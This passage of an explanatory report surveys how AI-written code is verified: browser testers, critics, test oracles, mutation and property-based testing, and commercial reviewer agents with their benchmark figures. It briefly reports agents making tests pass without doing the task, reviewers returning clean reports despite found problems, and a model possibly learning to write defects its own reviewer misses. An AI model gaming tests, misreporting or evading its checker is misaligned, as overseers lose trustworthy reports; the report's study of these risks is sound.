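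Replit's agent writes its browser tests as code, so it can save them and rerun them after later changes. A separate agent runs the tests and returns only its last observation, because the coding agent got confused when browser observations were mixed in with its code.

Suppose the invoicing program has a form for changing a customer's address. The tester types a new address and clicks the button, and the page shows "saved". The table lists three possible faults and the checks that would expose each one.

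| Check | The button only shows the message | The address is only in this browser | The address is only in the server's temporary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the "saved" message | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reload the page | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Open the page in another browser | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Look for the address in the database | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

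A reload test, like the one for a task list in the written version of Catasta's talk, would expose the simplest of these faults. Restarting the server would expose the temporary-memory fault, which might otherwise go unnoticed until a later restart erased every new address. The database check finds all three, but the tester should also create an invoice, because the program could store the new address correctly and still print the old one.

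### OpenHands' QA agent and critic

The QA (quality assurance) agent from OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, tests each pull request in a similar way. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes four phases. The QA agent reads the diff and description to find out what changed, installs and builds the program, uses the changed feature as a person would, and posts a report with its commands, their output and screenshots. If several quite different approaches fail, the report lists what the agent could not verify, so that readers don't assume an untested feature passed.

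Wang and Smith publish results for the company's code review bot but none for the QA agent, so it is unclear how many bugs the agent catches.

OpenHands also has a critic, a small AI model that predicts from the conversation and the agent's actions whether the work will succeed, without running the program. A low score can stop the agent early or make it try again. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that the company trained the critic on real work sessions, using signs of success such as whether the code survived later changes. Given one session that succeeded by this measure and one that failed, the critic scores the successful one higher about 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better.

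The critic is more useful for choosing between attempts. On benchmark tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Generating eight attempts takes a lot of compute, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that accepting the first attempt with a high enough score gave a similar gain with 83% fewer attempts. The critic still can't replace running the program, because it ranks real sessions correctly only 69% of the time.

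### How well browser testers find bugs

Results for browser testers vary widely. *WebTestPilot* (2026) reports precision and recall of 0.96 for its own tester on bugs planted in four web applications, one of them an invoicing program. An earlier tool had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69 on the same bugs. But *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream AI models all did poorly on 102 AI-generated web applications with known bugs.

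The difference is probably due largely to how much the tester knew about what to check. WebTestPilot compared each application with a written specification, while the models that Hong and colleagues tested had to explore the applications and work out for themselves what might be wrong. The bugs in that study were also deliberately subtle. *WebTestBench* (2026) scores deciding what to check separately from doing the checks, with one agent writing a checklist from the original request and another working through it. The second agent is unlikely to find a bug in a feature that the checklist leaves out, even if it works carefully.

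### Where the expected result comes from

A test oracle is the source used to determine the correct result of a test. For the early-payment discount, it could be the firm's offer to its customers, an accountant, or a trusted older program. Finding a reliable oracle is often harder than running the test, and software engineers call this the test oracle problem.

Suppose the firm's 2% discount still applies on day ten. The agent writes `days < 10` instead of `days <= 10`, so customers who pay on day ten lose their discount. Another agent then reads this code and writes tests for it.

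| Payment of a 100-euro invoice | Result of the faulty code | Expected result in a test based on the code | Expected result in a test based on the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Day 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three tests based on the code pass. When a customer complains a year later and a programmer corrects the function, the day-ten test fails. The programmer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and the test looks like evidence that somebody wanted the old rule.

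*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers planted small faults in code from 145 pull requests to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

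Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2% to 5% revealed the fault. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. In one example from SciPy, the planted fault made an ordinary function call crash, and the generated test checked that it crashed.

Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests that passed, between 11% and 29% required the faulty behavior. These percentages apply only to code with an undetected fault, so the share among all generated tests in a real project would be much lower. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model might detect more of them.

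Tests that enforce a fault tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. In most of the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the enforced faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

One remedy is to write the tests from the requirements without looking at the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five AI models on ten real bugs, and the expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behaviour. The sample was very small, though, and the researchers wrote the requirements after seeing how each bug had been fixed. Anthropic's sprint contracts have a similar advantage because the agents agree on them before any code exists. But the planner has guessed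 most of the details from a sentence or two, so the contract can still be wrong about what the user wants.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `<=` with `<` or 0.98 with 0.99, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected the change. The tool repeats this with many other changes. Tests that detect 13 of 20 changes score 65%.

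Suppose the corrected discount function has a single test, which expects 98 euros on day five. The test catches the change from 0.98 to 0.99, but misses the change from `<=` to `<` because both versions give 98 on day five. A second test for day ten would catch that change. Both tests run the same lines of code, so adding the second would not raise the coverage figure.

Some planted faults don't change how the program behaves. If the number of days is always whole, `days < 11` means the same as `days <= 10`, so no test can detect the change. If two of the seven missed faults were like this, the fair score would be 13 out of 18, or 72%.

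A high mutation score does not show that the code is correct. One possible mutant of the faulty discount function replaces `<` with `<=`, which makes the code correct. The day-ten test, one of the three based on the faulty function, fails on this mutant, and the tool counts that as a fault caught.

The best evidence that agents can write tests as good as people's comes from *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026). Leith compared the tests for Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, with mostly human-written tests from two established projects, Django and pandas. For each test, Leith undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed.

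| Project | Tests written by | Tests that failed when Leith undid the change | Planted faults caught in the changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Claude | 96.6% | 53.2% |
| Django | Mostly people | 97.7% | 48.0% |
| pandas | Mostly people | 95.4% | 45.0% |

Each score is for a single test, which does not need to catch everything, so catching about half of the planted faults is not necessarily poor. Leith also notes that mutation scores have no established absolute scale, so they are more useful for comparing tests than for deciding whether tests are good enough. Most of the tests that failed to detect an undone change ran the right code, but with an example where the old and new code behaved the same way, such as day five in the discount function.

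These results do not contradict Charoosaei and colleagues, because Leith measured whether tests detect changes in behaviour, and a test that enforces a fault can do that very well. The comparison also relies mainly on one AI-written tool, which does a very different job from Django or pandas.

### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

Planted faults can also help an AI system write better tests. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that starts with a description of an earlier privacy bug. An AI agent plants a similar fault in another part of the code, and the system keeps it only if the existing tests miss it. A second agent discards faults that don't change how the code behaves. A third writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

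In late 2024 the system processed 10,795 classes and produced 571 tests. Nearly half (277) covered no lines that existing tests had missed, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them. Messenger and WhatsApp engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

These tests protect existing behaviour, so they can't reveal a bug already in the code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that looks for bugs in a proposed change before the merge. It searches for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new.

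Such a failure may only mean that the change did what the engineer wanted. If the firm raises its discount from 2% to 3%, a test that expects 98 euros ought to fail. One version of Meta's system therefore infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code, lists ways the change could go wrong, and writes tests for those risks. This version found at least one suspicious failure in 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a version that did not use the purpose. Other programs and AI models then filter out likely false alarms.

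Over about six weeks in 2025, the researchers asked engineers about 41 test failures. Only eight, about 20%, were real bugs, but engineers needed just a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in Meta's products. The system focused on changes that Meta considered risky, so it would probably find fewer serious bugs in ordinary code.

### Testing a rule instead of an example

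An ordinary test checks one example, while a property-based test checks a rule on many generated examples. One rule for the discount function is that paying later must never make an invoice cheaper. The testing tool generates perhaps 100 combinations of amounts and dates. If one breaks the rule, the tool looks for a simpler one that also does, which makes the fault easier to find.

The tester does not have to work out the right price for every invoice, but a rule that is too weak will miss faults. The function with `days < 10` never makes late payment cheaper, so it passes this test. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that sorts a list in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. If the test checks only that the result is in order, a program that loses some of the numbers can still pass.

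Agents have found many real bugs this way. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 of the more promising ones and judged 56% valid, at a cost of about $10 per valid bug. One was in the widely used package NumPy, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

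Some of the apparent bugs were intended behaviour. For example, the agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate and came from a difference between calendars, though they agreed it was confusing.

Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and not yet responded to the rest. For 78% of the tests, the rule came from the program's documentation. Vibe-coded programs usually have no such documentation, so agents may do worse on them.

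The benefit also depends on the model. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, and the best agent found 83% of the bugs. Telling agents to use property-based testing changed the share of bugs they found by −8 to +42 percentage points, and stronger models did not always gain more.

### The tests that agents add to real projects

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. For changes of the same size in the same project, pull requests with agent involvement had 1.65 times the odds of changing test code. They added tests more often than other pull requests but modified or deleted existing ones less often. Over time, this could leave maintainers with more tests, some of them out of date.

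The added tests seemed about as good as other people's. They were more likely to check the result explicitly. In the 95 projects where coverage could be measured, there was no clear difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran, though coverage does not show whether the expected results were right.

Old tests can also keep passing without checking updated behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on these outdated passing ones. A loop that reacts only to failures gives the agent no reason to look at them.

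Agents also use more mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), a study of 1.2 million commits from 2025. Mocks make tests faster and are often sensible, but a test of the address form that uses a fake database will pass even if the real database rejects every address. Agents also sometimes make tests pass without doing the task.

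### Whether writing tests helps the agent

Writing new tests does not clearly help an agent complete its task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by six models to fix issues in Python projects. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote new test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%.

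Different models may succeed for different reasons, so the researchers also changed the instructions given to four of them. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of the 500 issues, as many as before, and its output grew by 20%. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 13 fewer issues but read about half as much text. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, though for Kimi a loss of up to six percentage points can't be ruled out.

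The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, which may explain why new ones added so little. They also used many of their test files to see what the program was doing. The files contained several times as many print commands as checks that a value was correct.

Tests may help more when an agent bases them on explicit requirements. *REAgent* (2026) describes such a system and reports that generated tests can substantially improve results even when some are wrong.

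A test that makes no difference to the current fix may still catch a later regression, provided that the agent leaves it in the codebase and its expected result is right. The experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues did not measure this benefit, because nobody had to maintain the code afterwards.

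## How does a reviewer agent find and filter defects?

A reviewer agent reads a proposed change together with the code it affects, lists possible defects, and tries to confirm or rule out each one before it comments. Filtering matters as much as searching, because developers soon ignore a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms. The main commercial reviewers therefore accept missing some defects in exchange for fewer wrong or trivial comments. Nearly all published figures about these reviewers come from the companies that built them.

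A built-in tester finds only faults that show up when it runs the program. A reviewer agent can also find faults in code that no test reaches.

### One pull request, step by step

Suppose the invoicing program has a function, `early_discount()`, that returns 0.02. A coding agent changes it to return 2, so that the customer's web page can display "2%", and updates the invoice calculation to match. Reminder emails use the same function, but the agent did not change the file that contains their code.

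```
discounts.py (in the diff)
-   return 0.02
+   return 2

invoices.py (in the diff)
-   amount = total * (1 - early_discount())
+   amount = total * (1 - early_discount() / 100)

reminders.py (not in the diff)
    amount = total * (1 - early_discount())
```

The changed lines work correctly together, so a 100-euro invoice still comes to 98 euros. But the reminder email now calculates 100 × (1 − 2) and shows the customer an amount due of −100 euros. Someone who reads only the diff can't find this error, because nothing in the diff refers to reminders. The tests pass because none of them checks the amount in a reminder.

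A reviewer agent might handle the pull request like this.

1. Gather context. The agent reads the diff, the description and the project's instructions for reviewers, then searches the codebase for every use of `early_discount()`.
2. List possible defects. It notes that reminders may show the wrong amount, that the invoice page may crash for customers without a discount, and that `amount` is a vague name. A second agent, working in parallel, also reports negative amounts in reminders.
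3. Check each one. The agent generates a reminder for a 100-euro invoice and gets −100. It also reads the code for customers without a discount and finds that the page handles them properly.
4. Discard the suspected crash, which the code contradicts.
5. Merge the two reports about reminders.
6. Rank what remains. The wrong amount is serious, and the vague name is too trivial to mention.
7. Comment on the changed line in `discounts.py`, pointing to the line in `reminders.py` and giving the −100 result.

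*How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to* (Yarger and Rogal, 2026) describes a similar bug at the delivery company. A pull request changed account numbers from plain integers to a new kind of identifier. Analytics programs elsewhere still expected integers and broke, so the company had to reverse the change.

Searching the codebase doesn't help if the affected code belongs to another program. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a one-line edit that renames a notification sent by OpenAI's Codex. The program still compiles, but a cloud service that listens for the old name would stop receiving the notification. OpenAI's reviewer can catch this because the Codex team wrote a rule about it in AGENTS.md, a file in the codebase with instructions for AI agents.

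In OpenAI's own test, such rules raised the share of required findings that the reviewer reported from 58.3% to 98%. The required findings were violations of the rules, so the improvement is little evidence that the rules help the reviewer find other bugs. Srikanth also warns that broad rules easily create noise, but gives no false-alarm rate.

### Reviewing only the diff

The simplest AI reviewer is one model that receives the diff and a request to find bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this early on. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the model flagged nonexistent syntax errors and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. A reviewer that can't see the rest of the code will miss some defects and lack the evidence that some suspected defects are harmless.

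OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. When GPT-5 could also read the whole codebase and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, but the review was slower.

Newer models seem to improve most on problems that span several files. In CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but up to 20% more in the harder reviews that involved several files. CodeRabbit sells AI code review and ran this test itself.

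### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for the value of a review comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The time saved is the time the defect would have taken up if the reviewer had not reported it. The table applies the rule to three imaginary comments, with all times in minutes. A false alarm wastes ten minutes in each case.

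| Comment | Chance it is correct | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 |
| Style remark | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 = −4.2 |
| Serious bug that is hard to check | 0.8 | 60 | 60 | 0.8 × 60 − 60 − 0.2 × 10 = −14 |

The style remark is the most likely to be correct, but it would waste three minutes of the author's time even if it were certain to be correct. The first bug report would be worth posting even if it had only a 22% chance of being right. A reviewer that follows this rule can't use the same confidence threshold for every comment, because the threshold depends on how much harm the defect would do.

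The third comment takes the author an hour to verify. Trębacz describes a similar case in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post. He was sure that a comment was wrong and discovered after an hour that it was right. A reviewer can save the author time by showing its evidence. If the comment about reminders includes the −100 result and the line that produces it, the author can check it in a minute.

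False alarms waste developers' time, and a developer who has seen many of them may also skip the next comment, which could be about a serious bug. OpenAI presents the rule as an aim and does not say that its reviewer calculates a value for every comment.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models that also write code. OpenAI prioritized precision and tried to raise recall only where doing so did not make the comments less reliable. Users can adjust this balance through their instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical bugs to reporting everything the reviewer finds.

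Experienced engineers judged the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found that comments from the specially trained GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those from GPT-5. These judgments are imperfect because, according to Trębacz, even experienced engineers find it hard to assess a comment on code they don't maintain.

OpenAI also uses automated checkers while training models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues advise against giving such a checker to developers. In training, a checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them. The checker may also have information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. In the invoicing program, a training checker could be told that the discount applies through day ten, and so mark `days < 10` as wrong. A deployed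 reviewer may have only the code, which doesn't show whether the firm meant nine days or ten.

Using one checker for both purposes could also harm the coding model. If training fits the model too closely to the checker, the model may develop overly cautious or artificial habits that frustrate users. OpenAI therefore trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

The company published these deployment figures in December 2025:

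- The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud.
- Authors change their code after 46% of the comments on those pull requests, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written ones.
- Within OpenAI, where the reviewer checks every pull request, authors act on 52.7% of comments.
- In October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.
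- More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

OpenAI also says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no numbers.

The reviewer seems to miss a larger share of bugs in AI-written code. The researchers collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and the gap widened when it used less computation.

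This test can't measure recall for bugs that nobody has found. If the old and new reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, the true recall is lower than the measured recall.

Recall may be weaker because the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. Trębacz also suggests that a model could learn to write code whose defects its own reviewer misses. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how useful the comments are on Codex-written and human-written pull requests, and considers 46% and 53% similar enough to be reassuring. However, these percentages cover only problems that the reviewer reported, so they would stay the same if it began to miss more bugs of every kind in Codex's code.

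The researchers consider over-reliance on the reviewer a serious risk, and Trębacz says some people at OpenAI already treat its approval as a sign that code is safe.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's Code Review service, launched in March 2026, uses several agents at once. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each agent looks for a different kind of problem in the diff and the surrounding code. A verification step then checks each possible defect against how the code behaves. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining defects by severity, and posts comments on the relevant lines. The service cannot approve a pull request or block a merge.

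Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports figures from the company's own use. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it introduced the system to 54% afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

| Size of the pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |
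| Fewer than 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |

The increase from 16% to 54% shows that many more changes now get detailed comments, but it does not measure how many defects the comments prevented. The 1% figure does not mean precision is 99%, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and a comment can be correct but not worth reading.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a pull request to TrueNAS, open-source storage software, reorganised some encryption code. The reviewer agent found that existing code next to the changed lines was erasing stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A person checking only whether the change was correct would have had little reason to look there.

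In another example, a one-line change at Anthropic looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said they would not have noticed the problem themselves. Anthropic picked both cases, so they are weak evidence of how often the reviewer finds something this serious.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25, though large changes cost more. The price matters most for small changes. If reviewing a small pull request cost $15 and such reviews averaged half a finding each, each finding would cost $30. Reviewing after every update finds new faults sooner, but the team pays for each review. To limit spending, teams can have the system review a pull request only once or only when someone asks.

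Anthropic has since added a separate service for developers who want a thorough check of a substantial change before merging it. The company says the service's agents independently reproduce every problem before reporting it. A review takes 5 to 15 minutes and typically costs $5 to $25. Anthropic publishes no comparison of the two services' accuracy.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026. A week later, GitHub added a Copilot option that combines the findings of eight reviewer agents, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*.

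Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that Anthropic's team now tries to use as little human review time as it can without causing more reversals or incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a process in which changes go through automated checks and AI review before people approve them according to risk.

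### Other ways to divide the work

Other companies have divided the searching and filtering differently. The costs and times in the table are not directly comparable because the systems review different code and use different models.

| System | Who searches | Who filters | Average cost of a review | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | Parallel agents, each looking for one kind of problem | A verification step | $15–25 | 20 minutes |
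| Cloudflare's reviewer | Up to seven specialist agents | A coordinating agent | $1.19 | Under 4 minutes |
| DoorDash's reviewer | A scout that picks out suspicious places | Two reviewers, then an attempt to disprove each finding | About $3 | 7 minutes |
| Alibaba's OpenCodeReview | One agent for each changed file | An agent that sees only the diff | Not given in dollars | 1 to 6 minutes |

Cloudflare's specialist agents cover areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each has a list of things to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions in the case of the security agent. A coordinating agent merges the results, reads the source code to check uncertain findings, and drops weak ones. Small changes get fewer agents, so the average cost ranges from $0.20 for a trivial change to $1.68 for a full review.

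Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in its review system's first month. Each change averaged 2.7 reviews because the system runs again whenever the author updates the code. Reviewing one change therefore costs about $3.25, compared with $40 to $68 for 2.7 reviews at Anthropic's usual prices.

Unlike Anthropic's system, Cloudflare's can block a merge. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of changes. That low rate may be a good sign, but Cloudflare does not say how many changes the system blocked. If it blocked only 1%, engineers could have overridden more than half of those blocks.

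DoorDash's first version also used specialist agents. Yarger and Rogal say these found simple bugs but missed problems involving several parts of the system. In the second version, two general reviewers each read the whole change, but they had so much to check that they overlooked real defects. DoorDash then added the scout, which reads the diff and notes anything suspicious without trying to prove it. The reviewers investigate only those places. Engineers changed their code after 60.2% of the serious findings, compared with an acceptance rate of 46% for an earlier product from another company.

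DoorDash later tested the scout by replaying 105 old pull requests. The table shows some of the results, with recall and precision weighted so that a critical defect counts eight times as much as a minor one.

| Reviewer | Scout | Real findings | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 115 | 20.2% | 89.8% | $0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 504 | 53.6% | 87.0% | $3.91 |
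| GPT-5.5 | None | 164 | 30.7% | 84.1% | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 276 | 19.9% | 91.5% | $5.95 |

DoorDash concludes that splitting the work broadens coverage but costs more. This is clearly true for Opus, but with GPT-5.5 the scout led to more findings and lower weighted recall, so the system missed more of the serious defects. DoorDash's production system, the second row, found about as many critical and high-severity defects as GPT-5.5 alone (52.8% against 51.7%), at five times the cost. Most of its extra findings were less serious, though it found 25 of the 40 critical defects, compared with 15 for GPT-5.5 alone.

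Alibaba's system, described in *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), gives its agents less freedom. It uses fixed rules to decide which files to review and what to check in each. One agent then reviews each file with a few limited tools. It can read other files, but no more than 500 lines at a time, and a search returns at most 100 matches.

The filter uses the same AI model as the reviewer but is given only the diff and the comments, because the researchers expect a model given all its earlier evidence to repeat its earlier conclusion. The filter can only delete comments, and it must keep any that the diff does not contradict. In the invoicing example, it would keep the comment about reminders, because the relevant code is in a file outside the diff. It would delete a comment saying that `early_discount()` still returns 0.02, which the diff contradicts.

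Li and colleagues tested OpenCodeReview on 200 real pull requests containing 1,505 expert-confirmed problems. Using Claude Opus 4.6, it had a precision of 33.9% and a recall of 20.0%. With the same model, Claude Code's local review command, which is not the managed Code Review service, found more of the problems, with a recall of 28.9%, but its precision was 7.2%. It made 5,980 comments, compared with OpenCodeReview's 889, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

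The researchers credit the filter for the higher precision, but they did not test the system without it, so the limited tools or the rules may have raised precision instead. Several of the researchers also helped create the set of test problems. The test counts a comment as wrong if it describes a real problem that is missing from the experts' list, so both systems' true precision is probably higher than measured.

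A reviewer agent may leave no comments on code it hasn't fully checked. OpenCodeReview skips a file if its diff is too large for the model to handle well. Anthropic's service does not block a merge when a review fails or times out. DoorDash found it needed a safeguard against clean reports on changes in which the agents had found problems. Repeated reviews of the same code also turn up different defects.

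### Maintenance problems

These reviewers are mainly designed to find code that does the wrong thing. On GitHub, OpenAI's reviewer posts only problems in its top two priority levels, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. By default, Anthropic's service looks for bugs that would break a program in use and ignores formatting and missing tests. With such settings, a reviewer may not flag a second discount function that duplicates the first.

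A reviewer can still report duplication under OpenAI's rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the second function will take up two hours of a maintainer's time. Removing it then saves an expected 36 minutes. If the reviewer is 90% sure that the function is a duplicate, and the other figures are the same as for the serious bug, the comment saves an expected 0.9 × 36 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 26.4 minutes. It would still be worth posting if the author needed 15 minutes to remove the duplicate. But the 30% is a guess about the future, whereas a reviewer can confirm the −100-euro reminder by running the code.

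Teams can ask for more of these comments. Anthropic's service reads a file of review instructions, where a team can add its own checks. At some settings, its local command also looks for code to reuse or simplify. At Cloudflare, the code quality agent produces nearly half of all findings.

Cloudflare also has an agent that checks whether a change has made AGENTS.md out of date. If a team switches to a new testing tool and forgets to update the file, coding agents will keep writing tests for the old one.

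## How accurate are reviewer agents, and do developers act on their comments?

In research benchmarks, the better reviewer agents of 2025 and early 2026 found roughly a fifth to a third of the known problems in pull requests. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, found 64% to 80% in an October 2026 test with different bugs. In data from public projects through November 2025, developers adopted about one in six of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with more than half of those that people suggested. The share of comments that are right depends heavily on how researchers judge them. In one set of comments by GPT-5.2, 4% were right by one measure and 84% by another.

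### Combining precision and recall

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 defects, and a reviewer agent has a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%. It finds 10 of the defects. Those 10 correct comments are a fifth of its 50 comments, so the other 40 are false alarms.

Researchers often combine the two percentages into one score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

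The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer can't get a good score by flagging every line. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A cautious reviewer with a recall of 20% and a precision of 50% finds four defects, raises four false alarms, and also scores 0.29.

The table compares the two reviewers, using the earlier assumptions that a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten.

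| | Noisy reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 40 | 4 |
| Minutes spent on comments | 50 × 5 + 40 × 10 = 650 | 8 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 80 |
| Minutes saved if a missed defect costs one hour | 600 − 650 = −50 | 240 − 80 = 160 |
| Minutes saved if a missed defect costs ten hours | 6,000 − 650 = 5,350 | 2,400 − 80 = 2,320 |

The cautious reviewer is better for a team unless its defects are expensive to repair later, in which case the noisy one is better. F1 doesn't account for repair costs, so a team can't use it to choose between them.

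### What counts as a real defect

To calculate precision or recall, researchers need a list of the defects in each pull request, but nobody has a complete list for real code.

Suppose a change to the invoicing program introduces three faults. The program now denies the discount on day ten, miscalculates invoices in Danish kroner, and shows −100 euros in reminder emails. A colleague notices the day-ten fault during review, and a customer reports the kroner fault a year later. A reviewer agent reports both of these and the reminder fault, which no person ever notices.

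- If the answer key contains past human comments, only the day-ten report counts as correct.
- If it contains later bug fixes, only the kroner report counts.
- If the researchers plant a bug of their own and list only that, none of the three counts.

The agent's precision is 33% with either of the first two keys, even though everything it reported was true. Researchers know exactly where planted bugs are, but these bugs may be easier or harder to find than programmers' real mistakes.

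For each known defect, some researchers also write a test that fails until the defect is fixed. The test shows whether the defect is gone, but not whether the reviewer's other comments were right.

Even a long list of later fixes is an incomplete record of a project's bugs. *PROBE* (2026) tests AI models on finding bugs in whole codebases, not on reviewing pull requests. Its answer key contains 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed, but omits any they have not fixed yet.

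### How many known problems reviewers find

Three sets of benchmark results cover models from 2025 and early 2026, each with a different kind of answer key.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests review tools against changes that human reviewers requested in 12 popular Python projects. Reviewers had asked for substantial changes in 500 of its 1,000 pull requests. In the other 500 they had not, and the researchers knew of no defect that the reviewers had missed. An AI model compared each tool's comments with the requested changes, and its decisions closely matched those of human experts.

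In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 human review comments into tests. They had a coding agent revise the code using each review tool's comments, then ran the tests. A tool got credit if a test that had failed before the revision now passed.

For *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that projects had later fixed and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They tested two models on 174 of these bugs in March. In November, they repeated the test with more reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2*.

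| Study | Reviewer | Known problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | PR-Review with GPT-5 | 35.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 32.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Devin | 24.8% |
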